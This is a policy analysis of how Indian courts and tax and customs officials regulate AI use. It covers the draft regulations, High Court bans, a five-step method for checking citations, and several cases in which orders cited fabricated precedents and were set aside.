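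Justice Prathiba M. Singh of the Delhi High Court also opposes compulsory disclosure for now. In August she predicted that declarations would become "templated affidavits", according to Thyagarajan's *AI disclosure will make lawyers' lives difficult*. Her prediction is probably right, and certificates of verification could become templated too unless courts penalise false ones.

She also argued that opposing parties are likely to expose fabricated material. They did in the Vijayawada property case, but in the Essel case the six citations stood through a full appeal in which both sides had lawyers.

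Singapore's courts take a middle course, as the law firm S.S. Rana & Co. notes in an analysis published by Chambers and Partners. Court users there need not declare AI use in advance, but must be ready to identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they verified them. The Indian committee could get much the same result by deleting the compulsory declaration and keeping the judge's power to ask. SCAORA also objects to that power, but this goes too far because a judge who suspects a case is fabricated needs to be able to ask where it came from.

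SCAORA also doubts that the Supreme Court can impose these rules on High Courts. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court regulate its own practice and procedure, and High Courts have their own rule-making powers. The rules partly meet this objection by letting each High Court choose when they take effect there, but the Apex Body could then set minimum standards binding on all courts. The committee has not said which power it is using, and it should do so before a litigant challenges the rules.

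Critics also question how well the safeguards would work. SCAORA warns of automation bias, the tendency of busy people to accept what a machine suggests, and wants AI kept out of functions that directly affect litigants until better safeguards exist. The digital-rights group SFLC.in (2026) considers the protection of sensitive judicial data inadequate. S.S. Rana & Co. doubts that courts have the expertise for annual audits, which their own staff would have to carry out without showing source code or data to outsiders.

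Indian courts already use several AI tools, including SUVAS for translation and SUPACE for examining case records. The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026) describes their adoption as ad hoc. The draft rules would give court officials a year to review the existing systems, but the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA) wants those reviews finished before the rules take effect.

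### Stricter rules in the High Courts

Some High Courts have issued their own rules ahead of any national ones. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court issued a policy on AI in the district judiciary, which Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) calls India's first. The policy bars judges from using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. The policy covers AI-powered legal databases as well as chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, India TV (2025) reported, and breaches can lead to penalties.

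Kerala's best idea is the audit log. Each time court staff or judges use AI, they must record the tool and how they verified its output, as Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) describes. The rule did not apply to the Vijayawada judge, who made her order in another state a month after Kerala introduced it. If it had, she would have had to record how she checked the four nonexistent cases. A log also saves a higher court from having to guess where a citation came from, as the justices had to in the Essel case.

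The Kerala High Court has made Adalat AI compulsory for recording witness statements across the state, according to Jagran. Andhra Pradesh also uses the platform.

The Gujarat High Court followed on 4 April 2026 with a policy that bars AI from decision-making and preparing judgments but allows it for research assistance, translation and administration (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*). Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court bans use of AI by judges, court staff* adds that judges and court officers are personally liable for AI-assisted output. The policy also covers legal assistants and interns, and Scroll.in's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* reports that a breach may bring disciplinary proceedings for misconduct. Including interns was wise, since an intern's use of ChatGPT led to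 the withdrawal of the CorMedix opinion in New Jersey.

The Punjab and Haryana High Court went further. Shortly after the Gujarat announcement, News Arena India reported that the court's chief justice had directed judicial officers not to use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to write judgments or do legal research. Officers who do so can expect action.

A ban on research with chatbots is easy to understand, and it would have prevented the Vijayawada order if the judge had obeyed it. But it is hard to enforce, and it discourages judges from explaining where a false case came from, because doing so means admitting they broke the rule. The Alternative Law Forum cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of responding judges used tools like ChatGPT for work, while only 9% of judicial officers had received any training or information about AI. A ban without an approved alternative will probably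 lead some judges to hide their use. Prathiba Singh's suggestion that the Supreme Court build an AI platform only for judges is more promising.

A High Court that adopted the national draft unchanged might have to relax its own rules. A blanket ban on using AI for research is hard to reconcile with the draft's presumption in favour of AI and its requirement that restrictions go no further than needed to address the concern behind them.

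### Five checks for each authority

None of these rules removes the need to look up a case. A reader can check an authority in five steps, starting with the easiest.

| Check | What the reader does | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the citation resolve? | Open the judgment in an official database | Nearly all of it |
| Does the name match? | Compare the parties, court and date with the citation | Most of it, allowing for abbreviations and spelling |
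| Is the passage there? | Search the judgment for the quoted words and note the paragraph | Nearly all of it, if the text is clean |
| Does it support the point? | Read the passage in context | Suggest problems for a person to examine |
| Is it still good law? | Look for later rulings and changes to the statute | List them, but not reliably judge their effect |

A neutral citation is the most convenient for a first check because it leads straight to the court's own copy. A reader given a reference to *Supreme Court Cases* may have to look there first, note the parties' names and the date, and then find the official text. A failed search does not prove that a case was fabricated, so the next step is to search by party name and in a second database.

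For the third check, the reader should search for the exact words. If they do not appear, the reader should try a short, distinctive phrase, because a scanning error or a missing comma may have made the search fail.

Of the six false citations in the NCLT's order, three would have failed the first of these checks, one the second and two the third. An ordinary program that looks up a reference, compares two names and searches for a string of text could have caught all six without AI or legal judgment.

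For the fourth check, a person should read the passage and enough of the judgment around it to know what the court decided. A genuine quotation may come from an argument that the court rejected, because judges set out counsel's arguments before answering them. It may also come from a dissent, or from a case with materially different facts. A language model can flag such problems, but in Verma's test the models tended to accept a wrong page when the case was on the right topic.

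The fifth check matters because a citation can pass the first four and still misstate the law. For example, an advocate could accurately quote Vidarbha Industries on the NCLT's discretion to refuse a lender's application, even though the May 2026 amendment removed that discretion.

The draft regulations do not require any of these steps by name. The duty of reasonable care to verify AI output probably covers the first four, because the committee defined hallucination to include both fabricated precedents and misstatements of real ones. It less clearly covers the fifth, since an accurate quotation from an overruled case contains nothing invented. Regulation 19 lets courts use AI to check citations but does not require it. The new verification authority could fill the gap by adopting a short list like this one.

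### Who should do the checking

The justices said in July that verifying every citation would be a hardship, and it would be if people did all the work. The Supreme Court had more than 93,000 pending matters in March 2026. If each contains ten citations and the first three checks together take two minutes per citation, checking them all would take 31,000 hours, or about 17 people working full time for a year. The advocates in a single case could do the same checks in twenty minutes.

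Advocates should therefore do all five checks on the authorities they cite, and file the official text with the relevant paragraph marked. They know why they are citing each case, and their clients already pay them to read it. Litigants without a lawyer need more help, such as access to a free database at the court office.

Court offices could use software to run the first three checks on every filing. The draft already allows AI to look for defects in new filings, and a citation that matches no case is a defect, just as a missing signature is. Even a good program would make mistakes, and wrongly flagging 1% of the 930,000 citations in this example would produce 9,300 false alarms. The office should therefore ask the advocate for a copy of the case before anyone alleges fabrication.

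Judges would then have two jobs that they cannot leave to the lawyers. They should read the authorities that decide a disputed point, as most would say they already do. They should also run all five checks on any case they find on their own, or have a named assistant run them and record the result.

A judge who plans to rely on a case that neither side cited could also send the reference to both sides and allow a few days for comment. In 2024, Essel's lawyers would then have had six cases to check before the tribunal admitted the application, and every reason to check them. Doing this for every routine citation would slow the courts, so judges should reserve it for authorities that bear on a point in dispute.

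## Customs and tax orders that cited fabricated cases

Like judges and tribunal members, tax and customs officials in India cite precedents in their decisions, and they write thousands of such orders a year. The draft AI regulations are meant for courts and tribunals and would not obviously cover these orders. Several officials have relied on cases that do not exist, including one who imposed a penalty of Rs 425 crore (4.25 billion rupees).

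### How officials decide tax and customs disputes

A customs penalty case normally starts with a show-cause notice, in which the customs department states what it thinks a trader did wrong and asks why it should not impose a penalty. The trader replies in writing and can ask for a hearing. An officer from the same department then decides the case in an "Order-in-Original", usually without a lawyer presenting the department's side.

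Income tax officers similarly examine a return, ask questions and issue an assessment order. Most assessments now go through the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which distributes cases electronically to officers the taxpayer never meets.

Indian law calls these officials quasi-judicial. They are not judges, but they must hear the taxpayer, apply the law and give reasons. In Union of India v. Kamlakshi Finance Corporation (1991), the Supreme Court held that revenue officers must follow the decisions of the appellate authorities above them. Officers therefore cite precedents on questions such as who has to prove a false declaration, and an order supported by good authority is more likely to survive an appeal.

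In court, each side normally sees the precedents the other relies on before the judge decides. A customs or tax show-cause notice mainly sets out facts and charges, and the officer may not look for precedents until after the hearing, while writing the order. In that case, the taxpayer's lawyer first sees them in the finished order, which demands payment.

Correcting a mistake at that stage can be expensive. Under section 129E of the Customs Act 1962, a trader must deposit 7.5% of the disputed duty or penalty before a first appeal, up to Rs 10 crore. The trader can instead petition the High Court directly, but it usually refuses if an ordinary appeal is available, unless the procedure was unfair or the officer had no jurisdiction.

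### The diamond penalty

On 8 October 2025 the Additional Commissioner of Customs in Surat imposed the Rs 425 crore penalty on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya, after finding that Gadiya had declared natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. The penalty came under section 114 of the Customs Act, which covers improper exports and allows penalties of up to three times the value of the goods if their export is prohibited. The Gujarat High Court upheld the penalty on 20 January 2026.

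In the Supreme Court, Gadiya argued that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles the officer cited. Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, wrote that he and Justice Sheel Nagu had checked each authority. Some of the cases did not exist or had fake citations. Others were real but did not establish the rule the officer cited them for. The government's lawyer, an Additional Solicitor General, did not dispute this.

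Datta did not name any of the false authorities or say how many there were. A list would have let anyone check them, as they can with all six listed in the July judgment in Pooja Ramesh Singh's appeal, and would have helped lawyers and officials recognise the same inventions in other orders. He also did not say whether Gadiya had raised the problem in the High Court, so it is unclear whether the judges there missed the false cases or nobody told them.

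The two justices set aside the penalty and the High Court's decision on 2 September, without considering whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds. He may still have to pay, because they revived the proceedings for a fresh decision.

They went further than the July bench by requiring a different officer of the same rank to decide the case and leaving it to the first officer's appointing authority to take whatever action was warranted. For an officer of this rank, that authority is formally the President of India and in practice the finance ministry. The ministry would still have to distinguish recklessness from an honest error, as the Supreme Court required in K.K. Dhawan. No disciplinary action appears to be on public record.

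### Whether the Court applied the "iota" rule

Datta quoted the July passage in full, including the sentence about an iota of fabricated material, but his own reason was narrower. He wrote that the officer's reliance on dubious material "proves fatal to the sustainability of the order", and did not himself call the order void or "no decision". SCC Online's *Supreme Court sets aside ₹425.27-crore Customs penalty order* (2026) also summarises the holding as one about reliance.

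In practice, though, the justices followed the strict approach. They did not ask whether the genuine authorities and the evidence about the diamonds could support the penalty without the false cases. But they did not need to apply the iota rule in its broadest form, because the officer had relied on several false authorities and the government did not defend the order.

The decision also extended the July ruling to customs officers who decide penalties. The passage that Datta quoted concerns advocates and judges, and he applied it to a customs officer without discussing the difference. The extension is sensible, because an official's order can take as much money as a judge's.

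A strict rule is easier to defend for orders written by officials than for those written by courts. In the insolvency case, the bank lost an order because of citations that it said it had nothing to do with. In a customs case, the winning side is the government, whose own officer wrote the order. Making the department start again delays the organisation that could have prevented the error, although the trader has to wait too.

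### Quanta Logistics

On 11 August 2026, 40 days after the July ruling, the Commissioner of Customs (Import-I) in Mumbai issued an order against the company Quanta Logistics. The order cited two Supreme Court judgments that the company could not find. On 1 September, Quanta asked the department for copies but did not get them.

The company petitioned the Bombay High Court, arguing that the Commissioner had used AI without thinking independently about the case. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that the company's senior counsel, Venkatesh Dhond, said the two judgments appeared in no database and might be hallucinations. He relied on the Gadiya decision. The department agreed that the court could quash the order, and Justices M.S. Karnik and Sandesh D. Patil did so on 30 October.

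The case proves less than the headlines suggest because the department consented. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest*, a research note by Kerry Thornhill, points out that the judges did not record checking the citations themselves and that the department did not admit using AI. The department had a strong reason to produce the two judgments if they existed, so its failure to produce them is good evidence that they don't exist, but weaker evidence about how they got into the order.

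The judges sent the case back to the Commissioner's office without requiring a different person to decide it. *AI-Generated Judgments* (Jha, 2026) reports that they set an eight-week limit for the new decision. The period began on 5 November, so it ends on 31 December.

Thornhill also points out that traders can catch some kinds of error more easily than others. Quanta could check the Commissioner's authorities because Supreme Court judgments are public. If the order had rested on an unexplained risk score from a computer, the company could not have looked it up and would have needed the department to keep the underlying data. If someone checks the citations, a fabricated precedent is one of the easier AI errors to expose.

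### Buckeye Trust and KMG Wires

The best-known early case in Indian tax law came from a tribunal. Buckeye Trust, a private trust, had received an interest in a partnership worth about Rs 669 crore, and the tax department wanted to tax it. On 30 December 2024, the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal decided against the trust. The order cited rulings, attributed to the Supreme Court and the Madras High Court, that lawyers could not find.

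The tribunal soon withdrew its order and reopened the appeal for a new hearing. The Income Tax Act 1961 allowed it to correct a mistake apparent from the record, so the trust did not have to go to the higher courts. There appears to be no public finding on whether the department's representative or someone at the tribunal supplied the false cases.

In KMG Wires, an assessing officer at the faceless centre cited the false cases. The company had declared an income of about Rs 3 crore, but in March 2025 the officer assessed its income at Rs 27.91 crore. Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* describes the larger figure as the tax demand, but it was the income the officer wanted to tax. Most of the increase, about Rs 22.7 crore, concerned loans from the company's directors, and the officer relied on three decisions that do not exist to justify that addition.

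Justices B.P. Colabawalla and Amit Jamsandekar cancelled the assessment in October 2025 and warned officials not to trust AI results blindly when exercising quasi-judicial powers. The assessment had other faults besides the false cases. The officer had treated about Rs 2 crore of purchases as unproven, overlooking a reply in which the supplier had confirmed them with documents. He had also not shown the company how he calculated the addition for the loans or given it a chance to object. Any court would probably have cancelled the assessment for those faults alone.

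The most useful part of the decision was its direction that, in the second round, the officer give the company at least seven days' notice of any precedents he wanted to rely on, so that it could respond. This addresses the main weakness of official decision-making, which is that nobody outside the department sees the precedents until it is too late. The Supreme Court could have imposed the same requirement in Gadiya's case, and it would be a good general rule for large demands.

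### Instructions to officers

The Gujarat state tax department issued the clearest instructions after one of its officers in Surat cited non-existent and irrelevant cases against a firm called Faiz Enterprise. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) describes his decision as a cancellation order under the Goods and Services Tax (GST), India's main tax on sales.

The officer, Devang Arvindkumar Yadav, admitted in an affidavit that he had used AI to draft the order. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* reports that he apologised unconditionally and said that he was on probation, was inexperienced, and had since attended training on using AI.

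On 18 August 2026, five days after the High Court first criticised the order, the state's Additional Commissioner of State Tax issued instructions to officers across Gujarat. They require an officer to:

- verify every judgment, statutory provision, rule, circular or notification found through AI against a primary official source
- find the original paragraph and reproduce it, if the AI tool has only paraphrased what a court decided
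- check that the judgment is still good law
- give reasons for rejecting the precedents that a taxpayer cites
- show independent reasoning on the law and the facts

These requirements are better than the draft regulations for courts because they specify what an officer must do instead of setting a standard of reasonable care. Reproducing the original paragraph would expose both an invented case and an invented passage. But the first requirement has the same gap as the draft, since it covers only material found through AI.

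On 20 August Justices A.S. Supehia and Vaibhavi D. Nanavati incorporated the instructions into their judgment and warned that any violation would be contempt of court. The warning may be harder to enforce than it sounds, because under the Contempt of Courts Act, disobeying a court's direction is civil contempt only if it is wilful. An officer who tried to check a case but missed an error would therefore have a good defence, though one who never opened the judgment would not.

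The instructions apply to state tax officers in Gujarat. They do not bind central customs officers, including those in Surat, who answer to the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs (CBIC).

It is less clear what the CBIC has told its own officers. Pulkit Verma's *Algorithmic Justice In Tax Administration* (2026) connects AI in GST adjudication with a step the board took on 26 October 2026. The board issued eight circulars with that date, according to IANS's *CBDT issues eight circulars to clarify GST reforms rollout* (2026), which describes guidance on matters such as registration, discounts and refunds. It is uncertain whether the board has also required officers to check precedents.

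In an earlier instruction, issued in January 2025, the finance ministry told its departments, including the one responsible for both tax boards, to avoid tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers because they put confidential government data at risk. If the Surat and Mumbai customs officers used a chatbot at work, they may have been ignoring this instruction. It does not address false cases that officers find on their own phones.

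### Whether the July ruling changed outcomes

| Case | Who introduced the false cases | Why the order fell | Consequence for the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye Trust, December 2024 | Not publicly established | The tribunal withdrew its own order | None on public record |
| KMG Wires, October 2025 | Assessing officer | False cases, overlooked evidence and an unfair procedure | Criticism in the judgment |
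| Faiz Enterprise, August 2026 | State tax officer, who admitted using AI | The state agreed to reconsider after the false cases came to light | Apology and training |
| Gadiya, September 2026 | Additional Commissioner of Customs | Reliance on false authorities | Appointing authority to decide on action |
| Quanta Logistics, October 2026 | Commissioner of Customs, by the company's account | The department consented | None ordered |

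Courts and tribunals cancelled all five orders, two of them before July 2026, so they were already cancelling orders of this kind without a rule that such orders are void. They were also willing to cancel official documents for careless use of AI even when no false precedent was involved. Bar and Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions* describes a notice from Amritsar whose annexure still included suggestions on how to improve the draft.

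The July ruling probably made these cases simpler to win. KMG Wires had three complaints, whereas Gadiya needed only one, and the Supreme Court did not consider the merits. The ruling also gives government lawyers little reason to defend such an order. The department conceded Quanta's case within 80 days of making the order, while KMG Wires waited more than six months, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

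The Vijayawada property dispute is the strongest evidence that the ruling could change an outcome. In January 2026 the Andhra Pradesh High Court let an order in that dispute stand because its legal principles were sound, which a High Court could not easily do now. No tax or customs case has yet tested the point. A test would require a department willing to defend an order with one false citation and several sound reasons, and in all three cases since July the government gave up or did not argue.

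News reports may also make the pattern look more consistent than it is, because journalists cover it when a court cancels a Rs 425 crore penalty over invented cases, but not when a commissioner removes a false citation on appeal and confirms the tax.
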